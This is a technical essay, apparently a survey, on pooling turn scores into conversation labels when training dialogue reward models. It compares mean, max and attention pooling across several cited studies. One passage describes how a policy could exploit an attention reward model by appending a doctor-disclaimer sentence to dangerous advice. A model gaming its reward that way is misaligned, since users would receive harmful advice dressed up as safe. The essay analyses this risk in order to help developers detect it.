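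Some false alarms occurred in recordings labelled as not containing the sound. In one, which contained a bicycle but no bus, the mean-pooling network scored some frames above the threshold for a bus, but low scores elsewhere kept the average down, so it correctly predicted no bus for the whole recording. A reward model could likewise give one harmless turn a high score in a conversation labelled good, and the low scores around it would keep the average down, so the mistake would add little to the loss.

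In mathematical reasoning, Jia and colleagues call summing or averaging step scores "uniform assignment" and object that every step gets equal credit whatever its part in the outcome. They compared their softmax-weighted method with several others, including ImplicitPRM, which scores a solution by summing over its steps. With a seven-billion-parameter model, ImplicitPRM averaged an F1 of 32.5 at locating first errors, compared with 40.2 for the softmax-weighted method. On the school-level problems, both methods located the first error in 51.2% of the wrong solutions, but ImplicitPRM recognized only 40.4% of the correct solutions as free of errors, compared with 91.7% for the softmax-weighted method. Equal credit would be expected to cause such false alarms, but they are weak evidence about pooling because ImplicitPRM also computes its scores differently, from the probabilities that two language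 models assign to the text. With a smaller model, ImplicitPRM did better than the softmax-weighted method on the school-level problems.

### One bad turn among many

If one bad turn in twenty scores 1.0 and the others score 0, the mean is 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model would classify the conversation as good, and ten turns would have to score 1.0 to change that. Gildenblat and colleagues warn of the same dilution in microscope slides, where a large amount of healthy tissue can outweigh a small tumour. Of the 42 slides with tumours in their test set, only 17 had tumour in more than 1% of their image tiles.

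Lowering the cut-off only partly helps. The cut-off would have to depend on the conversation's length, since one bad turn adds 0.05 to the mean of twenty turns and 0.01 to the mean of a hundred. The scores of harmless turns also vary. If they typically differ from their average by 0.1, independently of each other, the mean of a hundred varies by about 0.01 between conversations. That is as much as one bad turn adds, so the bad turn is hard to detect at any cut-off.

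Dilution is less severe when the model scores each prefix for whether anything has gone wrong so far, because every prefix from the first error onward is bad. An error in the third of twenty turns makes eighteen prefixes bad, so perfect scores average 0.90. If the error is in the last turn, the average is still 0.05. In the failed dialogues and agent runs that Baidya and colleagues examined, the first relevant turn came 59% to 84% of the way through on average. If everything after that turn counted as bad, the mean would be only about 0.16 to 0.41.

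Mean pooling discourages a collapse onto the last prefix. When the last of five prefixes scores 1 and the rest score 0, P is 0.20 and a bad label gives a loss of 1.61, so training strongly raises the other four scores. Those include the scores of any prefixes that end before the error, so mean pooling also penalizes the turns that came before it.

### When an average is the right rule

Averages suit graded ratings of conversations with many comparable turns and no decisive event. A student might rate a tutoring session 7 out of 10 because most of the explanations were clear and a few were confusing. On a scale from 0 (good) to 1 (bad), this rating becomes 0.3. Turn scores that average 0.3 fit the rating without making every turn look bad. The bag loss accepts fractional labels and is smallest when P equals the label.

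Averaging is a poor choice if the same student gave a 2 because the tutor taught one formula incorrectly and the student failed an exam. It would spread the blame for that one error over explanations that were fine.

Developers can check which case applies by having people label the turns in a small sample of conversations. If conversation ratings fall steadily as the share of bad turns grows, mean pooling fits. If they drop sharply at the first bad turn and then barely change, max pooling or noisy-OR fits better.

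### Dividing a rating with the help of listeners' faces

The recorded conversations that Lee and colleagues used, which people rated by how positive or negative they had felt, come close to the favourable case. Most of the ratings fell between 70 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The researchers called their method GELI, for "global explicit" feedback, meaning the rating, and "local implicit" feedback, meaning the listener's visible reaction to each utterance. It minimizes a weighted combination of two losses:

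L = λ × (R − (r_1 + … + r_T))² + (1 − λ) × (average of (f_t − r_t)²)

The first part compares the sum of the turn rewards with the rating R. The second compares each turn reward with f_t, which is 1 if a classifier labels the listener's facial expression as positive and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the balance between the two.

The reward model is a small language model with 406 million parameters that reads only text. Processing about 159 turns for every update would take a lot of compute, so training samples a subset of them, such as 32, and multiplies their average reward by the number of turns, T, to estimate the sum.

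The facial expressions are there because the sum alone provides too little information about single turns. The training set had 500 conversations, so each rating had to account for about 159 turns, and many different sets of turn rewards have the same sum. One that always fits is to give each turn an equal share. (With a mean, each turn gets the full score. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) does this on purpose when a dialogue has only one score.)

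Without the faces, the reward model gave each turn a nearly equal share. Its turn rewards had a variance of 0.023, compared with 0.078 when it also learned from faces. Lee and colleagues describe this sum-only model as very conservative and say it often converges to the mean.

The table shows how well each version predicted the ratings and how much more it rewarded utterances that received a positive expression. It includes two versions of the method's successor, in which a large language model divides up the rating.

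| Reward model | Squared error of the predicted rating | Extra reward when the listener looked positive |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating for every conversation | 245.5 | 0 |
| Sum only | 172.2 | 0.007 |
| Faces only | 1,546.2 | 0.256 |
| Sum and faces (GELI) | 176.9 | 0.063 |
| Language model, transcript only | 25.0 | −0.001 |
| Language model, transcript and listener's reactions | 24.3 | 0.012 |

Adding faces to the sum barely worsened the predicted ratings and made the extra reward nine times as large. When people read the same kind of text and judged whether the next utterance would please the listener, the corresponding difference was 0.087. The agreement with faces is partly a result of GELI training on them.

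Lee and colleagues then used each reward model to train Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, and asked 300 crowd workers to judge its replies. The workers saw replies from several models side by side and picked all those that met a criterion. They picked the GELI-trained model's reply as one that would make the user feel positive 44.3% of the time, compared with 26.7% for the original Llama 2, 25.3% after training on faces only and 16.3% after training on the sum only. The sum-only model did worse than the original on all eight criteria, even though its rewards fit the ratings best of the four.

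This is the most direct evidence that plain sum pooling can fail in dialogue, but it has limitations. Each model was trained only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. The workers judged single replies, and nobody tested whether the trained models earned higher ratings for whole conversations, which the reward was supposed to predict. Replies from the real people in the recordings also scored below the original Llama 2's on six of the eight criteria, so the workers may have favoured polished writing over natural talk.

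Facial expressions also measure something narrower than quality. A listener may smile at a joke or out of politeness, and a user who receives dangerous medical advice in a friendly tone may look pleased with it. Most assistants also cannot see their users. In text chats, the user's next message can provide a similar signal, and Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that uses its length and sentiment. This signal has the same weakness, because a user can thank the assistant for a wrong answer.

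### Dividing a rating with a language model

In 2025, the same researchers replaced the fitted sum with a prompt that asks OpenAI's o3-mini to divide each conversation's rating among its turns (*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback*). In one version the model receives only the transcript, and in the other it also receives written descriptions of the listener's reactions, based on features such as pitch, gaze, nods and smiles. In both versions, a small text-only model then learns to predict each turn's share, and its predictions serve as turn rewards.

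The squared error fell to about 25, a seventh of the sum-only model's error. But this error measures only whether the rewards add up to the rating, which they also do when the rating is split equally among the turns. By the other measure in the table, the version that read only transcripts gave utterances that pleased the listener no higher rewards than other utterances. The version with reactions did give them higher rewards, but by a much smaller margin than GELI.

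The researchers repeated the human study with new samples and added conversations in which one person gives another emotional support. The table shows how often workers said that a reply met each criterion.

| Reward used to train Llama 2 | Positive feelings, recorded conversations | Would talk to it again, recorded conversations | Would talk to it again, emotional support | Makes sense, emotional support |
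|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.0% | 16.3% | 17.1% | 92.0% |
| Sum only | 2.0% | 2.3% | 12.0% | 62.0% |
| Sum and faces (GELI) | 25.7% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 92.0% |
| Language model, transcript only | 25.3% | 20.0% | 31.1% | 83.0% |
| Language model, transcript and reactions | 23.3% | 21.3% | 39.9% | 77.0% |

The sum-only reward failed again, and it did even worse on the recorded conversations than before. But GELI's lead over the original model in positive feelings also shrank, from about 18 percentage points to 4. Using a language model to divide the rating worked about as well as GELI on the recorded conversations, and it didn't need a hand-designed rule for interpreting faces. On emotional support, the version with reactions produced the assistant that workers most often said they would talk to again, but its replies made sense less often than the original model's.

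A language model adds outside knowledge about which utterances matter, so it serves the same purpose as the faces. But the researchers report that small changes in the prompt's wording can change the rewards significantly, and that the model may misjudge conversations from cultures or fields it has little information about.

The shares do not have to add up to the total, either. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained agents for simulated social tasks such as negotiation. They argue that single utterances are only loosely related to success, since a misleading claim can help win a better deal. A language model reads the whole dialogue and scores each utterance's contribution from 0 to 1, and the method multiplies this by the outcome score. An utterance with a contribution of 0.8 earns 7.2 when the outcome scores 9 out of 10, but 1.6 when it scores 2. Good utterances therefore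 still earn less in failed dialogues, though less uniformly than under a mean, because the reward also depends on each utterance's own contribution. Different language models largely agreed on the contributions, with rank correlations above 0.7, so the scores are reproducible, but models with similar training could share the same mistakes.

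## Attention pooling: letting the model learn which turns matter

Attention pooling predicts a conversation's label from a weighted average of its turn scores, using weights that a small network learns to choose. Mean pooling weights every turn equally, and the softened forms of max pooling weight each turn according to its score. With attention, a low-scoring turn can have a large weight, or the reverse. This often improves predictions for whole conversations, but it also lets the model fit a label without scoring the turns correctly.

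The standard version comes from Ilse and colleagues. It starts from each turn's embedding h_t and computes one number, the attention logit:

a_t = v · tanh(V h_t)

The matrix V and the vector v are learned, and tanh squashes each number to between −1 and 1. A softmax then converts the logits into weights that add up to 1:

w_t = e^(a_t) / (e^(a_1) + … + e^(a_T))

The weights depend only on the differences between logits. In the running example, the harmless last turn has a weight of 0.60 and the dangerous third turn 0.20, so the last turn's logit is 1.1 higher. A gated version multiplies tanh(V h_t), element by element, by σ(U h_t), where U is another learned matrix. Ilse and colleagues added the gate because tanh is nearly linear for inputs between −1 and 1, which could prevent the network from learning complex relations.

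The formula assumes that a turn's importance can be determined from its content. If importance depends on the earlier conversation, the turn's embedding has to encode that conversation.

Because the weights add up to 1, a turn can gain influence only if other turns lose it. Deleting the harmless last turn of the example would raise the third turn's weight from 0.20 to 0.50, and P from 0.19 to 0.39. The weights in a good conversation also add up to 1, so a large weight doesn't mean that anything went wrong. How large a weight is also depends on the length of the conversation, since 0.20 is average among five turns but twenty times the average among a hundred.

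Concentrating weight on one turn takes much larger differences between logits in a long conversation than in a short one. For a turn to hold 90% of the weight, its e^(a_t) must be 36 times that of each other turn in a five-turn conversation, and 891 times in a hundred-turn one. Training on short conversations doesn't require a network to learn the larger gap. This may be why the attention probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short inputs missed most harmful requests in very long prompts, and did much better after training on long ones.

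### Three places to apply the weights

In *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, Jang and Kwon (2024) distinguish three forms of attention by where the weights are applied. Here g is the final layer that converts an embedding into a score.

- **Weighted embeddings:** P = g(w_1 h_1 + … + w_T h_T)
- **Additive:** P = g(w_1 h_1) + … + g(w_T h_T)
- **Conjunctive:** P = w_1 g(h_1) + … + w_T g(h_T)

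Ilse and colleagues proposed the form with weighted embeddings. They acknowledge that it produces no turn scores, but they suggest using the weights as a proxy. Their evidence is visual. In a bag of 13 handwritten digits that counted as positive because it contained a 9, the trained network gave high weights to all the nines. On images of colon tissue, a map of the weights largely matched the regions that experts had marked.

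For whole-image predictions on 100 colon images, attention had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.968, compared with 0.914 for max pooling and 0.866 for mean pooling over the scores of small patches. On 58 breast images, gated attention had an AUC of 0.799, but a plain average of the embeddings reached 0.796, so the benefit there apparently came from pooling embeddings rather than from learning weights. However, Du, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Multiple-Instance Learning from Feature Space to Probability Space* that pooling embeddings can degrade the representations a model learns when the data are complex.

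The additive form produces one number per turn, but the weight distorts it. Suppose each embedding is the log-odds of the turn's score. The second turn of the example scores 0.10, which is −2.2 in log-odds. Multiplying by its weight of 0.05 gives −0.11, which corresponds to a score of 0.47. A turn with a low harm score and a low weight now appears almost as likely to be harmful as not.

In the conjunctive form, the model computes an ordinary turn score p_t = g(h_t) and then weights it. The earlier calculation of P = 0.19 used this form. It is the natural choice for turn rewards because it keeps each turn's score separate from its weight.

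### Weight, score and contribution

A conjunctive model gives a developer three easily confused numbers for each turn. The weight w_t is the turn's influence on the prediction. The score p_t is the model's estimate of whether the turn is bad. The contribution w_t p_t is the part of P that comes from that turn.

| Turn | Weight | Score | Contribution | P without this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.19 |
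| Second | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.19 |
| Third (dangerous) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.140 | 0.06 |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| Last | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.39 |

A developer who treated the weights as blame would penalize the harmless last turn three times as heavily as the dangerous one. A high weight on a low-scoring turn is the opposite of blame, because the model uses that turn as strong evidence that the conversation went well.

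Contributions are better, because the third turn accounts for 75% of P. But the last turn has the second-largest contribution, twelve times that of the first, although the two have the same score. A turn's contribution also depends on the rest of the conversation. Without the last turn, the third turn's contribution would be 0.35 instead of 0.14. A turn can also lower the prediction even though its contribution is positive. The last turn contributes 0.03, but P would be twice as high without it.

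Scores have a different problem, because a higher weight can offset a lower score. Suppose the weights were 0.05, 0.05, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.10, and the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30. Every contribution would be the same as before, so P and the loss would be too. But the harmless last turn would now have a higher score than the dangerous third turn. We cannot tell from this conversation's label which version is right.

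Other conversations partly constrain the scores. If a conversation has only one assistant turn, that turn has a weight of 1, so its score must fit the label. But if a kind of turn gets almost no weight wherever it occurs, its score has almost no effect on any prediction, so the labels barely constrain it.

The model can even fit either label without changing the scores. With all the weight on the third turn, P would be 0.70, and with all of it on the first or last turn, P would be 0.05. The gradients show how training uses this freedom:

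∂P/∂p_t = w_t

∂P/∂a_t = w_t (p_t − P)

A bad label shifts attention weight towards turns that score above P, and a good label does the reverse. In the running example, a bad label pushes the third turn's attention logit by +0.55 and the last turn's by −0.44. It also pushes the logits of their scores by +0.22 and +0.15. The shift in weight helps here, but the harmless last turn has so much weight that its score logit is pushed up about two-thirds as much as the dangerous third turn's. Under noisy-OR, the push on the last turn's score logit was only +0.01.

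Now suppose the label is good and the third turn's score of 0.70 is a false alarm. The push on the turn's attention logit is −0.13, compared with −0.05 on the logit of its score. Training therefore reduces the turn's weight faster than it corrects the score. Once the weight is close to zero, the score receives hardly any gradient and can stay too high.

Jia and colleagues' softmax-weighted sum prevents these trades because it computes each weight from the turn's score, so a turn that scores 0.05 can never get more weight than one that scores 0.70. They warn that attention could put all its weight on the last prefix, as max pooling did in their experiments.

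### Can the model learn turn labels at all?

Jang and Kwon examine which pooling functions allow a model to learn labels for instances. They use the "probably approximately correct" framework, in which a method can learn a task if, given enough data, it will very probably produce a model whose error is close to the lowest possible for models of its type. They call a method learnable for instances if it can learn to label both the bag and every instance in it. They assume that the method can learn the bag labels.

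Jang and Kwon's main condition is that the prediction for an instance must depend only on that instance. An attention weight depends on all the instances, because the softmax normalizes across them. The weighted-embedding and additive forms multiply the embeddings by these weights before classification, so information about other instances enters each prediction. Jang and Kwon conclude that neither form is learnable for instances, but that the conjunctive form is, because its classifier works on unweighted embeddings. Max and mean pooling over instance scores also qualify, but only if the instances in a bag are independent.

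The proof for the conjunctive form treats the loss on a weighted average of scores as equal to the weighted average of the losses. This isn't generally true of cross-entropy, so the result is weaker than it sounds. If the running example has a bad label, the loss on the weighted average score is 1.67, while the weighted average of the losses, with the same label applied to every turn, is 2.36. Very different turn scores can also have the same loss, as the two sets of weights and scores above show. Conjunctive pooling avoids an obstacle that the other forms face, but it does not guarantee accurate turn scores.

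An experiment with handwritten digits supports the distinction between the forms. Each bag held ten digits, and its label depended on the combination of digits. For example, a bag with both a 3 and a 5 got one label, and a bag with a 1 but no 7 got another. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TransMIL relates the instances to one another before pooling their embeddings.

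| Method | Predicting bags | Predicting single digits |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted embeddings | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| TransMIL | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL was the best of the four at predicting bags but barely better than chance at predicting digits. The conjunctive model ranked single digits very well, although its average F1 across labels was lower for digits (0.64) than for bags (0.79). In a companion test, a max-pooling network had an F1 of only 0.33 on these bag labels, compared with 0.75 for the conjunctive model. The labels depended on combinations of digits, which a maximum over separate scores cannot represent.

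Jang and Kwon's theorem has another condition that matters for dialogue. A model cannot learn instance labels if its instance scores use outside information, such as the instance's position or a memory of earlier instances, although its weights may use that information. On synthetic records of website traffic, they measured how well models ranked the time points that explained each record's label, with 1 being perfect. A model without outside information scored 0.68. Adding a memory of earlier time points raised this to 0.71 when only the weights used it, but lowered it to 0.52 when only the instance scores used it.

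For a dialogue reward model, this suggests scoring each turn alone and letting the history affect only the weights. But a model that scores "Yes, twice a day is fine" alone has to give it the same score after every question, and a larger weight would only increase the influence of that uninformative score. If each instance is instead a prefix of the conversation, it includes the history, so using the history no longer breaks the condition. However, these prefixes overlap almost entirely, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will find the turn where the conversation went wrong.

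### Predicting from what is missing

In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt (2023) tested whether popular models follow the standard assumption that one bad instance makes a bag bad. They borrowed the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where it checks one property of a program with a small artificial case.

In the main test, each positive bag contains one to four positive items among ordinary ones. Every negative bag in the training data contains a marker, an item that is very easy to recognize. A model can therefore fit the training data either by detecting positive items, as the standard assumption requires, or by predicting "positive" whenever the marker is missing. In the test data, the marker moves to the positive bags. This doesn't affect a model that detects positive items, but a model that relies on the marker gets every bag wrong.

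The attention model of Ilse and colleagues had an AUC of 1.000 in training but 0.000 in testing, so it ranked every negative test bag above every positive one. Three other well-known models that combine embeddings did the same. The mi-Net network, which takes the maximum of its instance scores, had a test AUC of 1.000.

A dialogue dataset could mislead a model in a similar way. Suppose careful answers usually end with "please check with your doctor" and dangerous ones usually don't. An attention model could learn to treat conversations without this sentence as bad. A policy trained on its rewards would then learn to add the sentence to dangerous advice. Raff and Holt point to a comparable attack on antivirus software, in which attackers add harmless content to a malicious file to evade detection.

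Two more tests required a positive bag to contain two different kinds of item. In one, a marker moved between training and testing as before. In the other, negative test bags contained many copies of one kind, to catch models that merely count items. The table shows the AUC on test data. The CausalMIL model infers a label for each instance.

| Model | One kind of item | Two kinds, with marker | Two kinds, many copies |
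|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (max of scores) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| Weighted embeddings | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

No model passed all three tests convincingly. The standard assumption does not cover labels that require two kinds of item, so mi-Net's failures on those labels are unsurprising. Raff and Holt argue that the attention model's perfect score in the second test does not make up for its failure when only one kind is required, because that is a special case of requiring several.

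In these tests, the marker appeared in every negative training bag and in no positive one, a much cleaner signal than real conversations are likely to contain. The failures therefore show that a model can learn from an absence, but not how often it would do so on real conversations. Passing a test is also weak evidence that a method follows the standard assumption, because a method that ignores the assumption altogether passed the main test with an AUC of 0.998.

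Raff and Holt did not test conjunctive attention, but it can represent the same faulty rule. If the doctor sentence has a score of 0 and gets 95% of the weight wherever it occurs, and every other turn has a score of 1, then P is 0.05 for conversations with the sentence and 1 for those without it. Max pooling over separately scored turns cannot represent this rule, because adding a turn never lowers a maximum. Developers can check for the problem by adding routine harmless turns to conversations already labelled bad. If P falls sharply, the policy could exploit the same weakness.

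### Sparse evidence in failed dialogues

Baidya and colleagues made the most direct use of attention pooling on conversations when they tried to detect failing dialogues and agent runs before they ended. They chose attention because, in all five of their datasets, few turns were rated highly relevant to the failure, and those turns mostly came late.

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave these ratings after reading 100 complete failures from each dataset. Their agreement on the five-point scale was only fair, at 0.32 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A person who rated 50 of the failures without seeing the models' ratings found the same sparse, late pattern, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.74. But the language models knew that each conversation had failed, so hindsight may have drawn them to the turns where the failure became obvious. Baidya and colleagues treat the ratings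 as a description, not a measure of what caused the failures, and did not train on them.

A frozen language model embeds each turn together with up to 20 recent turns. One small network computes a risk score from the embedding and the elapsed time, and another computes an attention logit, a design called conjunctive pooling. Training compares the attention-weighted sum of the risk scores with the conversation's outcome.

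The softmax needs the whole conversation, which a live monitor does not have, so the researchers trained another network to estimate each turn's final weight from the conversation so far. The monitor multiplies this estimate by the turn's risk score to get the turn's contribution, and keeps the ten largest contributions as evidence. A final network combines them with the output of a simpler predictor, which was trained on conversation prefixes, each labeled with the conversation's final outcome.

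The table shows the highest accuracy that each version reached at any alert threshold.

| Dataset | Copied labels | Attention evidence alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 69.5% | 89.0% | 81.3% |
| Appointment booking | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.7% |
| Requests for donations | 64.7% | 74.5% | 67.6% |
| Tasks in phone and web apps | 74.8% | 79.3% | 76.8% |
| Household tasks in a text game | 92.5% | 96.4% | 94.6% |

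The combined model beat copied labels by 2 to 12 percentage points. The 3-point gain on donation requests may be due to chance, since the test set had only 102 conversations. Attention evidence alone was the most accurate on every dataset, but it raised its alerts late. On a measure that rewards both accuracy and early alerts, it scored 0.12 for appointment booking, compared with 0.51 for the combined model.

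This is good evidence that attention helps predict the outcome of a conversation, but much weaker evidence about turn scores. The ten largest contributions made up more than 90% of the total in every dataset, which shows that the model relied on few turns, though ten is a sizeable share of the 21 to 53 turns in a typical conversation. Baidya and colleagues caution that this concentration does not show which turns were truly important, and they did not compare the contributions with the relevance ratings turn by turn.

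That comparison would be worth making, because the late alerts have two possible explanations. The signs of failure may have come late, as the ratings suggest. Or, because each embedding also includes earlier turns, the attention network may have learned that the latest embeddings predict the outcome best. The contributions could help to assign credit in the first case, but in the second they would mostly reward or penalize whatever the assistant said near the end.

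### Weights that fail on new speakers

In *Weakly Supervised Temporal Modeling of Latent Dynamics in Dyadic Conversations*, Chowdhury (2026) found that attention weights learned from some speakers did not carry over to others. The study used recordings of 53 pairs of people working together on nine tasks over video calls. After each task, both people rated how mentally demanding and how rushed it had felt, and the average of their ratings served as the label. The instances were 30-second windows, about nine per task. The model's inputs were features such as interruptions, pauses, response times and pitch, not the words spoken.

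Chowdhury left one pair's recordings out of training, tested each model on that pair, and repeated this for all 53 pairs. Attention pooling improved accuracy but overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training pairs that did not hold for new ones. Simple models that averaged the features over the whole task, ignoring their order, did best overall.

The setting differs from assistant training. A rating of effort reflects the whole task, so averaging suits it better than it would suit a harm label. Windows without words also give an attention network little content for judging importance. The dataset was small, with at most 477 recordings, but many collections of rated conversations are no larger, and the one Lee and colleagues used had 500 for training.

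Attention is especially prone to overfitting because its weights can fit a label even if the scores are wrong. A network that recognizes how a certain pair talks can learn to put weight on whichever windows produce the correct label for that pair. Developers of dialogue reward models should therefore test on users who are not in the training data. Holding out some conversations isn't enough if the same users appear in both the training and test sets.

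### Overconfident predictions

A model can rank conversations well and still give probabilities that are too extreme. Geysels, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration in Multiple Instance Learning*, studied this problem in the diagnosis of ovarian tumours. Their data covered 1,457 patients at 11 medical centres. Each patient had 1 to 30 ultrasound images and one label, benign or malignant.

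They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The table compares gated attention with other rules, first on new patients and then on patients from centres absent from the training data.

| Method | AUC, new patients | Calibration error, new patients | AUC, new centres | Calibration error, new centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of image scores | 0.905 | 0.033 | 0.863 | 0.020 |
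| Maximum of image scores | 0.904 | 0.172 | 0.861 | 0.144 |
| Mean of embeddings | 0.893 | 0.069 | 0.867 | 0.100 |
| Maximum of embeddings | 0.895 | 0.036 | 0.871 | 0.086 |
| Gated attention | 0.906 | 0.087 | 0.871 | 0.106 |

Attention pooling ranked patients slightly better than averaging the image scores did, but its calibration error was more than twice as large for new patients and five times as large at new centres. Its predictions were too close to 0 or 1. Geysels and colleagues also tried giving less weight to images the model was uncertain about, but this made little difference.

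Attention weights cannot be the only cause, because a plain mean of embeddings was also overconfident and nearly as badly calibrated at new centres. The maximum of image scores had the largest error, since one image with too high a score determines the result. The mean of image scores also had an advantage it would lack in most dialogue data. The networks behind it scored images separately, and most images of a patient with a malignant tumour probably show the tumour, whereas most turns in a harmful conversation may be harmless.

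Learned weights can still make overconfidence worse. Training on a conversation labelled bad shifts weight towards its highest-scoring turns, and training on one labelled good shifts weight towards its lowest-scoring turns, so predictions on the training data become more extreme in both cases.

The study used weighted embeddings, which give no scores for single images, and it had no image labels for testing calibration. In a conjunctive model, though, overconfidence about the conversation must also appear in the turn scores. A weighted average cannot exceed the highest score in it, so if P is 0.95, at least one turn must score 0.95 or more. Developers often correct overconfident predictions by rescaling them after training, but rescaling P would not change the turn scores.

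## Why helpfulness does not follow the one-bad-turn rule

The rule that one bad turn makes a conversation bad fits most harm labels because later turns cannot undo a violation, and a conversation without a violation counts as harmless. Helpfulness labels usually reflect whether users got what they came for and how much time and effort it took. A wrong answer may do no lasting damage if the assistant corrects it, and one good answer can make up for many failed attempts. A conversation with no bad turn can still fail if the user never gets the answer they needed. A model trained on such labels with max pooling learns inaccurate turn scores, even if users rate every conversation carefully.

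### Success as an "or", an "and", or both

Suppose a user's laptop won't connect to the internet. The assistant suggests four fixes that don't work and a fifth that does, and the user gives the conversation 5 stars. One good turn was enough, so the conversation would have been bad only if every turn had failed:

Y = min(y_1, …, y_T)

A conversation counts as helpful if at least one turn helps, which is the standard multiple-instance assumption with "positive" meaning good instead of bad. If four failed fixes each score 0.90 for unhelpfulness and the successful one scores 0.10, the minimum is 0.10, the mean is 0.74 and the maximum is 0.90, so only the minimum matches the user's judgment that the conversation was helpful.

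Swapping the labels also changes which one is more informative. When one good turn is enough, a bad label means all five turns failed, while a good label rules out only one of the 32 possible patterns of good and bad turns. Under the one-bad-turn rule, a good label means every turn was good, so a developer who applies that rule to the laptop conversation treats the 5-star rating as proof that all four failed fixes were good answers.

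Many conversations contain several requests, and each may need an answer. The conversation then succeeds if every request gets a good answer in at least one turn, which is an "and" over requests and an "or" over the turns that address each one:

Y = max over requests of (min of y_t over the turns that address the request)

Suppose the user also asks how to back up some files and how to get a refund. The four failed fixes still score 0.90 each and the successful one 0.10. The answer about backups scores 0.05, and the answer about the refund scores 0.80. The minimums for the three requests are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.80, and the prediction is the largest of these, 0.80. The failed refund request makes the conversation bad, while the four failed fixes don't count because another fix worked. Taking the minimum within each request applies Foulds and Frank's presence assumption to good turns.

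To use this rule, the developer has to know which turns belong to which request, and a label for the whole conversation doesn't include that information. A language model could probably sort most turns correctly, but if it mistook one failed fix for a separate request, that fix alone would make the whole conversation count as bad.

The meaning of a turn score also has to change, from "wrong or rude" to "does not resolve the request". Otherwise a polite greeting would get a low score, and under the minimum any conversation containing one would count as a success. With the new meaning, a sensible clarifying question gets a high score, although asking it may have been the right thing to do. If the assistant asks six such questions and the user leaves before getting an answer, the conversation has failed even though a careful reader would not call any of its turns a mistake.

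### One mistake, three endings

A student asks an assistant to plan the budget for a club trip for 30 people. In the second of its eight turns, the assistant adds up the bus fares for only 20. The conversation could continue in three ways:

- **Left standing.** The assistant never corrects the total. The student discovers the mistake when the money runs short and gives the conversation 1 star.
- **Corrected at once.** The assistant gives the right total in its third turn. The student has lost a few seconds and gives 5 stars.
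- **Corrected after five turns.** The assistant uses the wrong total in the next five turns to set the price per person, the deposit and the payment dates. It corrects the total in its eighth turn, so the student has to redo much of the plan and gives 3 stars.

On a scale from 0 (good) to 1 (bad), these ratings become 1, 0 and 0.5. Suppose the reward model scores each prefix 0.90 if the plan contains an uncorrected mistake at that point and 0.05 if it doesn't. The table compares three ways of combining the eight scores.

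| Version | User's label | Max | Mean | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left standing | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Corrected at once | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Corrected after five turns | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Max pooling gives all three versions the same score, and noisy-OR predicts at least 0.93 for each. The last score separates the corrected versions from the uncorrected one but doesn't reflect the wasted work. The mean ranks the versions as the student did, because it reflects how long the mistake lasted. But if the assistant made the mistake in its eighth turn and never corrected it, the mean would be 0.16, the same as when it corrected the mistake at once.

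Scoring each turn only on its new work doesn't help. If the model took the wrong total as given, all three versions would get the same turn scores, and any pooling function would give them the same overall score.

The rating also depends on when the user gives it. A student who rated the conversation before discovering the uncorrected mistake would probably have given it 5 stars.

### What max pooling learns from corrected mistakes

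Under max pooling, when the assistant makes a mistake and corrects it at once, a good label for the conversation lowers the mistake's score. At a score of 0.90, the good label pushes the logit down by 0.90, while a bad label for the uncorrected version pushes it up by only 0.10. One well-rated correction therefore cancels the effect of nine bad ratings.

The score settles where the two pushes balance. If the mistake is always the highest-scoring turn and a share b of the conversations that contain it have a bad label, the average loss is

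−b log p − (1 − b) log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = b. If users rate 70% of the conversations with an arithmetic slip as good because the assistant corrected it, the slip ends up with a score of 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model has learned that arithmetic slips are harmless.

That number accurately predicts how often a slip leads to a bad rating, but it is a poor measure of the turn's quality because it depends on how attentive users are. A glaring error that everyone catches will score lower than a subtle one that few people notice until it causes trouble.

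A model that reads prefixes can fit the labels more easily by scoring every prefix low until the last one and then checking whether a mistake is still outstanding. Under max pooling, this collapse onto the last prefix gives the same loss as the correct scores with harm labels but a lower loss with helpfulness labels, so training on helpfulness favours the collapse. In the version where the assistant corrects the mistake at once, accurate prefix scores give a loss of 2.30, while scores of 0.05 throughout give a loss of 0.05.

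An experiment by Jia and colleagues gives some idea of how much such labels matter, though it used mathematical reasoning. In a balanced set of 30,000 solutions, they replaced some of the correct ones with solutions that contained an error, keeping the label "correct". They then trained with the softmax-weighted sum at a temperature of 0.2. When they replaced 20% of the correct solutions, the average F1 for locating the first error fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

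This is reassuring for occasional mislabelling, but repair can make a much larger share of dialogue labels misleading than the experiment did. Even at 20%, only about one in six of the solutions with errors had a good label, so most solutions with any given kind of error were still labelled bad. If users forgive most mistakes of some kind, most conversations with those mistakes will be labelled good, and collecting more ratings won't fix that.

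### Removing the mistakes before applying the rule

Defenders of the one-bad-turn rule can reasonably reply that it is being applied to the wrong instances. A corrected mistake is no longer part of what the assistant is telling the user, so the rule should apply only to what the assistant has not corrected. Jia and colleagues propose something similar for mathematical reasoning in which a model backtracks, abandoning one line of argument and trying another.

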